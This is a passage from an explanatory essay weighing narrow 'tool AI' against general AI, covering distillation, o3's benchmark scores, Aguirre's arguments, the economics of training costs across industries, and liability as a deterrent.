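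Developers can also make a narrow system from a general one, commonly through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. Aguirre says companies already do this because small models are cheaper to run, and suggests using half of a computing budget for general training and half for one field. The result might be better than any person in that field and nearly as good as a person elsewhere. This could make narrow products competitive, but somebody still has to build the large general model first, and its owner may prefer to sell that.

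The test results of general models are evidence on the other side. Aguirre reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, had scored 88% on a set of PhD-level science questions, on which human experts averaged 70%, and had solved 25% of a set of problems designed to challenge leading mathematicians. A general model was already making progress in mathematics, a field that should suit narrow systems well because software can check every step of a proof.

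This doesn't prove Aguirre wrong, because he objects to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A model that only answers test questions is general and capable but not autonomous, so his objection doesn't apply to it. The scores also don't show that o3's knowledge of law or cookery helped. A model trained only on mathematics and science with the same amount of computing might have done as well, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. It would also be a useful test of Hubinger's STEM AI.

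Narrow and general systems can also work together. Much like Drexler, Aguirre suggests combining AI components with ordinary software in ways people can monitor, so that only the combined system is both general and highly capable. A general model that uses narrow ones as tools may be better than either alone. Narrow systems would then stay in use but would not replace general ones.

Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this a real drawback. The argument for waiting is that people can build AGI later if it proves safe, but can't undo a catastrophe, so almost everyone would still get the benefits eventually. People who are already seriously ill might not, and much of the harm from waiting would fall on them.

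### Who pays

A business that uses AI for one job often loses little by limiting it. The clinic's assistant can't help with algebra or tenancy agreements, but patients never needed it to. In return, the clinic can test the assistant more thoroughly and explain it more easily to a regulator. The drawbacks it does notice are wrongly blocked requests and the work of maintaining the lists.

The developer of a general model, by contrast, can spread the cost of training across many industries. If a model costs $1 billion to train and sells in 100 industries, each has to contribute only $10 million on average. If the developer could sell it in only one, that industry would have to cover the whole amount, unless a narrow model were much cheaper to make. Some narrow models are, such as AlphaFold, but a good medical assistant may need a lot of general training first.

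Mateusz thinks the largest AI companies have no interest in systems that are safe because they are limited. Aguirre agrees about their motives, and points out that a company able to replace human labour could capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. But Aguirre expects tool AI to be an enormous industry too, with more room for start-ups, which AGI would put out of business. If so, limiting scope would most hurt the few companies that hope to build AGI first.

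Developers of general-purpose models have less reason to object to limits that their customers apply. Anthropic can sell the same model to a clinic that allows it four tools and to a programmer who allows it hundreds. It can also sell the same weights with different safeguards, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers lose much more from a limit on what the model learns, because it removes an ability for every customer.

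Liability could make limiting a product's scope the more profitable choice. Suppose the general version would earn an extra $100 million a year but had a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year. The general version would still be more profitable if courts made the company pay a tenth of that, but not if the company had to pay all of it. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is the weakest deterrent for the largest disasters. Aguirre therefore regards it as a stopgap until regulation is ready.

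There is little public data on how tightly companies restrict the agents they use. Wang and colleagues' survey covers the settings that agent products offer, not the ones companies choose. Singapore's guidance describes the limits that Dayos and MSD set, but companies that appear in a regulator's guidance are probably more careful than most.
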